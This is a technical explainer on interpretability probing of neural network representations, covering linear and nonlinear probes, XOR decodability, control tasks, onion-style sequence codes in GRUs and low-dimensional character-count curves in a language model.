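The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits a and b is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the activation vector is (a, b), its four possible values are the corners of a square, and XOR is one of the two labellings of those corners that no line can separate. The best linear regression predicts ½ for every input and has an R² of 0.

Now suppose the network adds a coordinate c·(a AND b), where c is a small number. A single ReLU unit can compute the AND, since ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Neuroscientists say that cells which respond to combinations like this have mixed selectivity. Because

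a XOR b = a + b − 2·(a AND b)

a linear probe with weights 1, 1 and −2/c now computes XOR exactly.

Suppose c = 0.01 and all four combinations of bits are equally common. Each bit has variance 1/4, and the new coordinate has variance 3c²/16, or about 0.00002, which is about 0.004% of the total. Because a AND b correlates with both a and b, a linear function of a and b can predict part of this coordinate. The part it cannot predict has variance c²/16, which is about 0.001% of the total.

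The first two principal components keep 99.999% of the variance, but a linear probe for XOR on those components has an R² of about one in a billion. On the full vector, a linear probe with weights 1, 1 and −200 has an R² of 1. XOR itself predicts only 0.001% of the full vector's variance. A researcher who plotted the two leading components would see a square and might reasonably think that the network represents only a and b.

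The large weight makes the probe sensitive to noise. Suppose each coordinate also has independent random noise with standard deviation σ. For small c, the best linear probe has

R² for XOR ≈ 1 / (1 + 16σ²/c²)

| Noise σ | R² for a | R² for XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

The readout loses half its R² when σ reaches c/4, a noise level that has no visible effect on decoding a. Decoding accuracy therefore depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise in the direction the probe reads, not on the signal's share of the total variance. A language model's activations contain no random noise of this kind, but other features of the text can interfere with a probe in a similar way when they vary along the direction it reads.

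Width can compensate for noise. If a network holds 4,000 copies of these three coordinates, each with its own independent noise of σ = 0.01, a probe can average them, which raises its R² for XOR from 0.06 to 0.996. The AND coordinates still account for about 0.004% of the variance the bits produce.

A penalty on large weights has much the same effect as noise. Even without noise, adding 0.001 times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error shrinks the XOR readout to 0.6% of its proper size and cuts R² to about 1%. Two researchers who probe the same activations with different penalties could therefore disagree about whether XOR is decodable.

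A linear classifier can reach 75% accuracy on XOR without any AND coordinate, because a line in the plane can put three of the four corners on the correct side. A score of 75%, though well above chance, therefore shows only that a and b are present.

### What a flexible probe tests

A nonlinear probe doesn't need the AND coordinate, because it can compute XOR from a and b itself. Its success therefore doesn't show whether the network had already computed XOR.

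Tiago Pimentel and colleagues generalised this objection in 2020 using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a layer is an invertible function of the input, it has the same mutual information with a label as the input does. For a finite set of sentences, invertibility only requires that no two sentences produce the same activation vector, which is easy to achieve in thousands of dimensions. A probe with no restrictions and unlimited training data would then measure how well the label can be predicted from the sentences themselves, not how the network arranges the information. It would score equally well on every layer, on an untrained network, and on an encrypted copy of the text.

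Also in 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed measuring the information that a specified family of predictors can use. Their definition compares two average prediction errors, each minimised over the family and measured as log loss:

usable information = (lowest loss without the activation vector) − (lowest loss with it)

Usable information equals mutual information when the family contains every possible predictor. With a smaller family, it can increase from one layer to the next, because a layer can carry out a computation that the family can't. For example, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities gets 0 bits of usable information about XOR from (a, b) alone, while a small neural network gets 1 bit. After a layer adds a noiseless AND coordinate, both get 1 bit. This also explains how Alain and Bengio's linear probes could improve with depth in image classifiers even though no layer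 adds information about the label.

The choice of predictor family partly determines what question a researcher is asking. Linear predictors are a natural choice for finding out what one linear map in the next layer could extract. But the random-features theorem also applies to linear predictors, so even a strict linear probe can succeed on a wide representation in which the variable is not prominent.

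### When a linear probe misses a linear feature

A failed linear probe is also ambiguous. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates linear representation from linear accessibility, two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation is the simplest form of the subspace account, in which each feature has one fixed vector. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation vector recovers the feature's value, up to an error ε.

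A one-dimensional example shows that the claims differ. Let two independent bits, p and q, produce the activation p + 2q. Both features are linear in the first sense, since each adds a fixed amount to the activation. The four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a nonlinear probe can recover both bits. A threshold at 1.5 recovers q, but no single threshold recovers p, which is 0 at activations 0 and 2 and 1 at activations 1 and 3. The best linear probe for p has an R² of only 0.2.

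Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a network needs for m features when at most k of them are active at once. With a nonlinear decoder, the number is proportional to k·log(m/k), a classical result from compressed sensing. For linear probes, they prove that the network needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and that k²·log m is enough. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for a nonlinear decoder and nearly quadruples it for a linear one. A model short of dimensions could store features linearly that a linear probe can't recover.

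The lower bound comes from interference. A probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, in proportion to the dot product between its probe vector and the other feature's representation vector. In a table of these dot products, with a row for each probe and a column for each feature, the diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the rest close to 0. Such a table must have high rank, but its rank can't exceed the number of dimensions. With too few dimensions, many off-diagonal entries must therefore be larger than ε/k in absolute value. Garg and colleagues use a counting argument to show that some probe then has at least 2k such entries, of which at least k have the same sign. Activating those k features together pushes the probe's error above ε. They prove a similar bound for features that are only on or off, and it still holds when the probe adds a constant and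 an increasing activation function such as a sigmoid.

Their construction for the upper bound uses random directions. In 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees room for a million on/off features, all linearly readable if no more than four are active at once. This guarantee covers the worst combination of features, and typical combinations interfere less.

Even when a linear probe does succeed, its weights may point in a very different direction from the one in which the network stores the feature. Garg and colleagues prove this with a simple construction, their Proposition 9. Take nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, c₂, … for the features, plus two more, u and v, and set

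representation vector of feature i = cᵢ + λu

probe vector of feature i = cᵢ + λv

The dot product of a probe vector and a representation vector is close to 1 when both belong to the same feature and close to 0 when they belong to different features, so every probe works. But with λ = 10, each feature's probe vector is about 89 degrees from its representation vector. The representation vectors of different features are only about 8 degrees apart, and so are their probe vectors.

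A probe trained with a small penalty on its weights would drop the λv part, because no feature produces activation along v. But the remaining probe vector, cᵢ, is still 84 degrees from the feature's representation vector. Adding cᵢ to an activation would change the probe's output as intended, but it would not reproduce what the network does when the feature is present.

With λ = 10, the proof's bound for this arrangement requires nearly 15,000 times as many dimensions as with λ = 0, and the vectors are about ten times as long. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all representation and probe vectors have length close to 1 and the error is small, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide and the vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular. The proposition shows that one cannot in general infer a feature's storage direction from a probe's weights, but measurements are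 needed to determine whether trained networks come anywhere near this extreme.

### The argument from transformer architecture

The theorems so far make few assumptions about the network, but transformers may be an exception. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture forces features into fixed linear subspaces. Attention copies information between positions through a fixed linear map, and the last layer turns activations into logits through another, the unembedding matrix. Features that pass through such a map must be in a form it can transmit.

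Saurez and colleagues call a feature communicable if it takes the same value in more than one context and a linear interface can recover that value. The interface computes a dot product w·h, where h is the activation vector and w is a fixed weight vector. If the dot product is the same in two contexts, their activation vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that whatever is relevant to the feature lies in a subspace that depends on the feature and the model but not on the context.

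The proof assumes linear decodability, so it can't explain why features are linearly decodable. It shows that a fixed linear readout has a fixed readout direction, which is true of every example above. In the XOR example, the direction has weights 1, 1 and −200. The 20-frequency loop has a fixed direction for cos θ although it fills 40 dimensions, and a random network has one for every function that a linear probe can read from it. The theorem doesn't require the feature to account for a minimum share of the variance, and it doesn't limit the dimension of the cloud as a whole. It also doesn't determine the direction in which the network stores the feature, which Garg and colleagues show can be almost perpendicular to w.

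Saurez and colleagues make a stronger claim about storage. They propose that the activation vector for a word such as "France" points in the direction shared by all contexts that express the same concept, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3-8B, they compared the vectors for class names with those for descriptions that don't mention the name. In 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset, the name was on average closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes. Using only the names as class directions, the best head correctly classified 84% of animal descriptions and 52% of emotional sentences, with six classes in each case. These figures overstate what a typical head can do because they come from the best of many. The results are evidence that the name and the descriptions share a component, but that component can be small compared with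 the rest of the vector.

In a further experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. In some runs, this network reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 97 answers. In other runs, the number embeddings formed a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. This supports the architectural argument better than the theorem does, since it indicates that a model without a linear output layer doesn't need linearly readable answers. The link between linear decoding and a simple shape could be specific to modular arithmetic, for which circles are a natural solution.

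The argument also does not fully cover computation inside the transformer. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function after a linear map of its input, so it can compute XOR from a and b even when the previous layer has no XOR direction. A variable can therefore influence the output without being linearly decodable at every intermediate layer. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge a similar exception for the query and key computation, which determines the attention weights.

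Limits on weight size are a better reason to expect simple geometry than the linearity of the readout. Reading XOR from a faint coordinate takes a weight of −200, and the nearly perpendicular arrangement of Garg and colleagues needs long vectors. Kutluozen and colleagues hypothesise that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, pushes a network to use high-variance directions for the variables it reads out. This pressure acts only on variables that the network reads through penalised weights. A probe can pick up many others, such as an XOR that the network computes by accident and never uses.

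## Experiments with known ground truth

Researchers who generate a network's inputs from a short list of variables know every way two inputs can differ. They can then measure the geometry of the network's representations directly and check whether it is as simple as a successful probe suggests. Kutluozen and colleagues, who restated the random-features theorem for probes, did this in October 2026, first with points in a square and then with computer-drawn scenes.

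### Running the regression backwards

Kutluozen and colleagues use "linear world model" for a strong form of the subspace account, in which the activation vector is a linear function of the variables plus a remainder that has little variance and doesn't correlate with them. The variables must therefore account for most of the variance in the activations, which is a much stricter condition than being linearly decodable.

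To test it, they use the reverse regression from the previous section, which predicts the activations from the variables:

reverse R² = 1 − (squared error of the best linear prediction of the activations) / (total variance of the activations)

Reverse R² has a ceiling. Linear predictions from r variables fill at most r dimensions, and no flat r-dimensional subspace contains more variance than the first r principal components do. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the PCA eigenvalues in decreasing order,

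ceiling = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Two earlier examples show why the ceiling matters. For the weak coordinate beside a strong one, reverse R² is about 1% and the ceiling is 99%, so the variable could have explained far more of the variance. For cos θ and sin θ on the 20-frequency loop, reverse R² is also low, at 5%, but this equals the ceiling because no two directions in the 40-dimensional representation hold more of the variance.

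Another measure, spectral concentration, rescales the first r principal components to equal variance and averages the fraction of each component's variance that the variables predict linearly. It is close to 1 when the leading components lie along the directions that encode the variables. The last test is transfer, which requires a probe trained under one condition, such as one drawing style, to work under another.

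Like reverse R², the other tests are linear, so they can give a low score to a variable encoded along a curve. High scores are necessary but not sufficient to show a linear world model.

### Points in a square

In the simulation, each input begins as a random point in a square, so two coordinates describe it completely. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions turns the point into a more complicated input, and a small ReLU network maps that input to an activation vector. Kutluozen and colleagues varied the width of this network from 4 to 1,024. They trained some networks, together with a linear readout, to output the two coordinates, and left others untrained.

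The ordinary probe soon stopped distinguishing them. By a width of about 100, the untrained network also gave a forward R² (the usual R², for predicting the variables from the activations) of nearly 1. The results at width 1,024 were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Variance in the top two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 25% |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 80% |
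| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.6% |

The untrained network's points still lie on a two-dimensional surface, because every activation vector is a continuous function of two numbers. Plotted above the decoded square, this surface looks like a saddle, while the network trained with weight decay produces a flat plane. The untrained network's surface is neither flat nor aligned with the variables, but its intrinsic dimension is as low as that of the trained networks. A linear probe can still decode position from the saddle because the decoded position doesn't depend on the surface's height above the square.

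Kutluozen and colleagues expected reverse R² to approach zero in wide untrained networks, and they attribute its levelling off near 0.2 to finite width. But adding more random units of the same kind should produce a plateau, since roughly the same share of each unit's variance is linear in the coordinates. That share was already 25% in the cosine inputs.

The other diagnostics separated the networks less cleanly at large widths. The untrained network's spectral concentration rose from 0.31 at width 64 to 0.71 at width 1,024. Its reverse R² at that width was also roughly four-fifths of its ceiling, so the leading directions of a wide random network can follow the variables fairly closely, even though most of the network's variance lies elsewhere. A transfer test, with probes trained on the middle of the square and tested near its edge, separated the networks at small and moderate widths, but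 the untrained network did nearly as well as the trained one at large widths.

The difference between the two trained networks supports the hypothesis that weight decay favours simple geometry. Without weight decay, the top two components followed the two coordinates almost perfectly, but a fifth of the variance lay outside those components. Weight decay removed nearly all of that variance. However, the penalty applied to every weight, so the experiment can't separate the effect of penalising the readout from that of shrinking unused parts of the network.

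### Rendered scenes

Kutluozen and colleagues then built SVG-World, a collection of drawings that each contain four people and two animals. They drew the same layouts in two styles, underwater and Western, with 10,000 images in each. They probed for the 12 position coordinates of the people and animals.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3, an image model that Meta trained without labels, using its 768-number summary vector for each image. Linear probes recovered the positions with an average forward R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for an untrained copy. Much of this gap came from the probe's fixed penalty on large weights, which lowered the untrained copy's score more because its activations have far less total variance. When the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each model, the trained model scored 0.91 and the untrained copy 0.66.

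Reverse R² was only 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. In the underwater style, this was 35% and 5% of the ceiling, respectively. The pretrained model also concentrated the position information in fewer directions. Its top 17 principal components contained 90% of the variance that positions predict, compared with the top 55 to 59 in the untrained copies.

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds structure aligned with the variables but falls well short of a linear world model. Their check on raw pixels complicates the first half of this conclusion. After they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, the pixel values alone gave a forward R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² of 0.17, which was 42% of the ceiling. The pretrained model's summary vector has a reverse R² of 0.19 with the tuned penalty, so positions account for only a slightly greater share of its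 variance than of the image's. The difference is larger for activations averaged over image patches, which reach 0.28. The pretrained model's much bigger advantage over the untrained copy may be partly because a random network moves position information into directions with little variance.

The probes transferred partly between styles. With the patch-averaged activations, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained model, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. On the summary vectors, even after the predictions were rescaled to suit the new style, R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the untrained model. Kutluozen and colleagues treat this gap between the trained and untrained models as their strongest sign of learned structure. The gap did not appear in every model. Probes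 on CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, transferred hardly better than probes on its untrained copy, and probes on the older ResNet-50 transferred worse than those on its untrained copy.

All six pretrained vision transformers tested on SVG-World had a higher reverse R² than their untrained copies. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had better decoding but lower prominence than the smallest, with a forward R² of 0.91 versus 0.86 and a reverse R² of 0.17 versus 0.26.

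Results on four other image collections were mixed. Three (dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D) show a single object with known properties such as shape, position and colour. The fourth, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The table gives scores for DINOv3, with the pretrained model before the slash and the untrained one after it.

| Images | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of the ceiling |
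|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |

On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the untrained network looks far more like a linear world model than the pretrained network does. The images show a single object on a plain background, so a few simple properties account for much of the variation in the pixels. The same holds for the representations of a random network that stays close to its input. On 3D Shapes, raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84. A high reverse R² can therefore come from simple images rather than from anything the network learned.

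Reverse R² also depends on how researchers encode the variables. Kutluozen and colleagues tried three numerical encodings, which treated angles and categories differently. For two of the six combinations of model and single-object benchmark, the choice of encoding determined whether the pretrained or the untrained network scored higher. They therefore advise against reading the score as a measure of a model's quality, and they warn that it undervalues variables stored on faint, rarely active or overlapping directions. A large unexplained remainder can come from curvature, from variables outside the chosen list, or both. Separating these would take further measurements, such as estimates of intrinsic dimension.

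### Control tasks with random labels

Untrained networks are one baseline for a probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced another, which keeps the same network but makes the labels arbitrary. In their control task for part-of-speech tagging, each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

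Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar tagging accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also compared layers of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant. Its second layer gave about the same accuracy as a random representation but much higher selectivity.

Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objected that control tasks are a different kind of task from real ones. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task memorises each word's tag, so the control task is a poor comparison for a task that requires context.

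Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task, so that control accuracy measures the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by running the same control task on a randomly initialised model, and accuracy fell substantially. Control accuracy therefore also depends on the representation, a difficulty that bears directly on geometry.

Cover's theorem suggests that, as with the weekday groupings, this happens because a linear probe can fit many more random labellings when the word centroids spread over many dimensions than when they lie on a flat ring. Low selectivity can therefore reflect a high-dimensional arrangement of the words, even when the probe is very simple.

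Researchers still use control tasks, and they now match them more closely to the shortcut they want to exclude. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning leads to success on a question. A probe could score well just by recognising the state's position in the text, since some positions succeed more often than others. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This is good evidence that the states contain information beyond their position, but it doesn't show the geometric structure of that information.

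### Combinations with no evident use

In 2024 Sam Marks ran experiments to refute a claim by Rohin Shah, but the results supported it. Shah had claimed that when language models linearly represent two features, they also tend to linearly represent the XOR of those features, even when they have no obvious use for it.

Marks took about 3,000 true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing the word "not". He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He trained linear probes on activations from layer 14 of Llama-2-13B at the final full stop. One target was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", which is true when exactly one of the two holds. The probes predicted it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements, well above the 75% that a linear classifier can get from the two features alone.

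A linear probe could decode the XOR, even though the XOR began to appear only around the sixth principal component, while the two basic features were visible in the first and third. Marks also centered the activations of negated and unnegated statements separately, which prevents a linear probe from detecting "not", and the XOR probe still worked.

Random nonlinear features do not seem enough to explain this. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the two basic features but did not exceed 75% accuracy on the XOR. The random-features theorem guarantees a readout only when there are enough random features for the target, and real statements vary in many ways besides the two that define this XOR. Shuffling may also disrupt how the model carries information between positions, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of training on XORs in particular.

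Commenters on the original post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, suggested several explanations. One commenter passed artificial inputs through random ReLU networks and found a decodable XOR only when the inputs contained many redundant copies of each feature. This fits the earlier calculation, in which averaging thousands of noisy copies made a faint XOR readable. Another suggested that a model computes feature A slightly differently when feature B is present, because the two share attention heads and neurons. A linear probe could read any systematic difference of this kind. Marks leaned towards the idea that the probe adds up weak signals from many useful features that each correlate slightly with the XOR.

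The effect does not always appear. One commenter used an internal model to combine the Alice marker with the sentiment of product reviews, and probes scored no more than 75% on the XOR, despite scoring above 90% on each feature. Others found that probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one stage of training.

Decodable XORs could make probes unreliable on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature a on examples in which feature b is always 0. On those examples, a XOR b equals a, so the training labels fit both features equally well. If the activations vary equally along the directions for a and a XOR b, the probe gives the two directions equal weight. When b changes to 1, a XOR b becomes the opposite of a, so the two contributions cancel and accuracy falls to 50%.

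Linear probes often generalise reasonably well in practice, plausibly because XORs are represented faintly. If the XOR's direction has half the amplitude of a's and there is no noise, a probe with the smallest possible weights still classifies every example correctly when b changes, though its margin shrinks to 60% of what it was. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found the same asymmetry in a toy network trained to compute ANDs of its inputs. Both a feature and an XOR were linearly decodable, but the squared readout weights for the XOR summed to nearly six times as much as those for the feature, so a probe with a penalty on large weights would favour the feature.

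### Sequences stored by magnitude

In the examples so far, linear probes succeed even where the geometry is complicated or the variable is faint. But a network can also store and use a variable that has no linear subspace of its own. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) reports such a case in gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep all their memory of it in a single hidden vector.

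The task was to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. The natural linear solution gives each position its own subspace. Networks with 512 or more dimensions did this, but the smallest ones used the same directions for every position and distinguished the positions by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified version in which the hidden vector is

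h = e(first token) + 0.4 × e(second token) + 0.16 × e(third token) + …

where e gives each token a fixed vector. The first token dominates because all the later ones together add up to less than 0.67 of its size. The network outputs it and receives it back as the next input, which lets it subtract that token's vector from the memory. The second token is then the largest, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since the network peels off one layer at a time.

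A two-token sequence shows why a linear probe has difficulty. If the tokens' vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the component of h along the vector for "c" is 1 when "c" comes first, 0.4 when it comes second, 1.4 when it comes in both places, and 0 when it is absent. A threshold at 0.7 detects whether "c" comes first. No threshold on this component detects whether "c" comes second, because 1 lies between 0.4 and 1.4. The activation p + 2q in the previous section posed the same problem.

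Csordás and colleagues compared several interventions to find out what the trained GRUs used. In the linear interventions, they learned a subspace for each token position, or for each pair of neighbouring positions, and replaced its contents with those from another sequence. In the onion intervention, they added the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, scaled for the position. An intervention succeeded if the network then produced the intended sequence. They also trained linear probes to decode the whole sequence from the hidden vector.

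| Dimensions | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion intervention | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 64, without feedback | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

At 64 dimensions, both linear interventions almost always failed, while the onion intervention worked 87% of the time. Holding its scaling constant across positions reduced the success rate to 21%. The behavior of the network's gates also supports the onion interpretation. In the small network, the gates closed gradually and together over the sequence, so each new token entered at a smaller scale. In the largest network, different groups of gates closed sharply at different positions.

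The last row of the table reports a control for the possibility that the search for subspaces doesn't work in small networks. These GRUs also had 64 dimensions, but they did not receive their own outputs as input while repeating the sequence, so they could not peel off tokens in the same way. They learned a linear solution, and the methods that had failed before found it.

The success of the onion intervention is weaker evidence by itself, because the intervention also worked in large networks that had separate linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that its adjustable scaling can imitate the sharp gates of those networks. The case for an onion in the small networks therefore depends on the combination of failed linear interventions, a successful onion intervention and gradually closing gates.

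The network with 256 dimensions is an intermediate case. A linear probe decoded its sequences 89% of the time, but replacing one subspace per position succeeded only 18% of the time. Replacing subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked almost perfectly. A researcher with only the probe result would probably have assumed that the network stores tokens separately.

At 64 dimensions, a small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, decoded only 4% of sequences, whereas a probe designed to peel off one token at a time reached 97%. Csordás and colleagues conclude that decoding an onion without such token-by-token feedback is impossible, but the experiment shows only that the nonlinear probes they trained failed to learn it. The GRU can reproduce the sequence from the hidden vector, so the vector evidently determines the sequence, and a sufficiently large and well-trained probe could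 in principle decode it too. The scores also appear to count only fully correct sequences. A probe that got each token right 60% of the time, independently, would decode only about 1% of nine-token sequences, so the linear probe may have read some tokens, most likely the early ones.

Whether the onion is nonlinear depends partly on the definition of linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn's view that linearity concerns how features behave under addition and scaling. The onion meets the addition condition because it is a sum of token vectors. It fails the scaling condition because scaling a token's vector changes which position the token belongs to, rather than the strength of a feature as in a linear code. It is still a simple code that fits in a few dozen dimensions.

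It is unclear how common such codes are. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes on small recurrent networks that had read sequences of six numbers. The probes were almost perfect at every position in plain recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions in two gated designs, GRUs and LSTMs. This is compatible with gated networks storing information partly nonlinearly, but the lower accuracy could have other causes.

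### From toy models to large ones

Known ground truth helps mainly by making failures easier to interpret. In the simulation, two coordinates determine everything, so the variance that they can't predict linearly must come from curvature. In photographs of celebrities, unexplained variance could also come from lighting, pose or anything else missing from the 40 attributes. Likewise, the failure of the linear interventions on small GRUs is informative because Csordás and colleagues could train a network of the same size in which those interventions worked.

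Knowing the label of every input doesn't establish what the model computes. Marks knew the XOR label of every statement, but not whether it was useful to Llama-2-13B. One commenter pointed out that combining other features with the presence of "not" might help a model handle negation. Marks considered a different pair of features a clearer example, whether a text ended with "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Even there, the only evidence that combining them was useless was that nobody could think of a use.

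Toy settings also can't establish how often large models use a given geometry. The networks trained in the simulation had to output the two coordinates that Kutluozen and colleagues later probed, whereas language models and DINOv3 are trained on objectives that don't specify such variables. Onion representations suit a memory that the network reads in a fixed order, and the linear interventions worked on this task once the GRUs had enough dimensions. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they note that language models, although much larger, must fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream, which could create a similar pressure.

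## Low-dimensional curves found in language models

Some variables in ordinary text are nearly as easy to control as the inputs of a toy network. One is the number of characters since the last line break, which a short program can count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this number to determine where to break a line. It is the strongest case for the manifold account in a language model because it covers both the attention heads that build a curve and the ones that use it.

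### Counting characters in a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To continue such a text correctly, a model has to predict a line break when the next word no longer fits. It receives tokens, not characters, and has to infer the width from earlier lines. In the study's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine characters including its space, but only eight are left.

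Gurnee and colleagues removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and wrapped the text again at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. They also trained a linear classifier with a separate set of weights for each count from 1 to 150, and its typical error was 5 characters. The first probe's R² implies a similar error, of four or five characters depending on how the counts are distributed. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, the probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the counts lie along a straight line or a curve.

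Six principal components explain 95% of the variance among the 150 centroids at layer 2. The centroids form a curve that resembles a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one but spans about six linear dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for sparse features, using a dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder's but trained on several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million features track the character count. Each responds to one range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Two features are active at once for most counts, and the ten together reproduce the curve with slight kinks. Bhalla and colleagues saw the same tiling by overlapping ranges in synthetic data. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, which suggests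 that the division is not arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object.

The researchers first tried one-dimensional regression probes and patching, but made little progress and did not find the curve this way. They later concluded that they had been probing for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They learned which variables to look for from the sparse features.

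### Why the curve ripples

A single direction would be a poor way to store 150 counts. Neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguishable despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. The model also rescales activation vectors before using them, which removes much of the difference in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep the counts distinguishable but use 150 dimensions.

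A low-dimensional curve is a compromise between using few dimensions and separating neighbouring points. Bending the curve more moves those points further apart. For example, if 150 points are evenly spaced on a flat circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are 0.042 apart. On a three-frequency version of the earlier 20-frequency loop, scaled so that its vectors also have length 1, they are 0.090 apart.

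The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. On this six-dimensional curve, the cosine similarity between two points drops to −0.44 when they are 75 degrees apart and returns to 0 at 120 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing", a term from signal processing, and found it in the centroids, the probe weights and the feature directions.

The researchers reproduced the ripples in two mathematical models. In the first, they specified an ideal pattern in which each point on a circle resembles only its neighbours, then computed its best approximation in five dimensions. The approximation had ripples, an effect called ringing. In the second, they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve. Ripples are therefore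 expected when many ordered values share a few dimensions, but neither model shows that training gave Haiku the objective of making only neighbouring values similar.

### Comparing two counts by rotation

The curve also lets the model compare the current count with the line width. At each line break, the model uses a second curve to store the width of the line that just ended. An attention head computes how much to attend to an earlier position by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the earlier one. Each vector is a linear function of the activations at its position.

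In the heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, the two linear maps rotate the curves relative to each other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product then peaks when the line is nearly full, and the head attends to the previous line break. A code with one direction per variable could not do this, because linear maps can only stretch or shift such a code. The dot product would essentially multiply the two numbers, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the limit.

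Gurnee and colleagues used probe vectors to measure how closely the representations of count and width align. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the probe for a count and the probe for a width never exceeds about 0.25. After the boundary head applies its query and key maps, the similarity reaches almost 1 for pairs in which the width is slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost none of this pattern.

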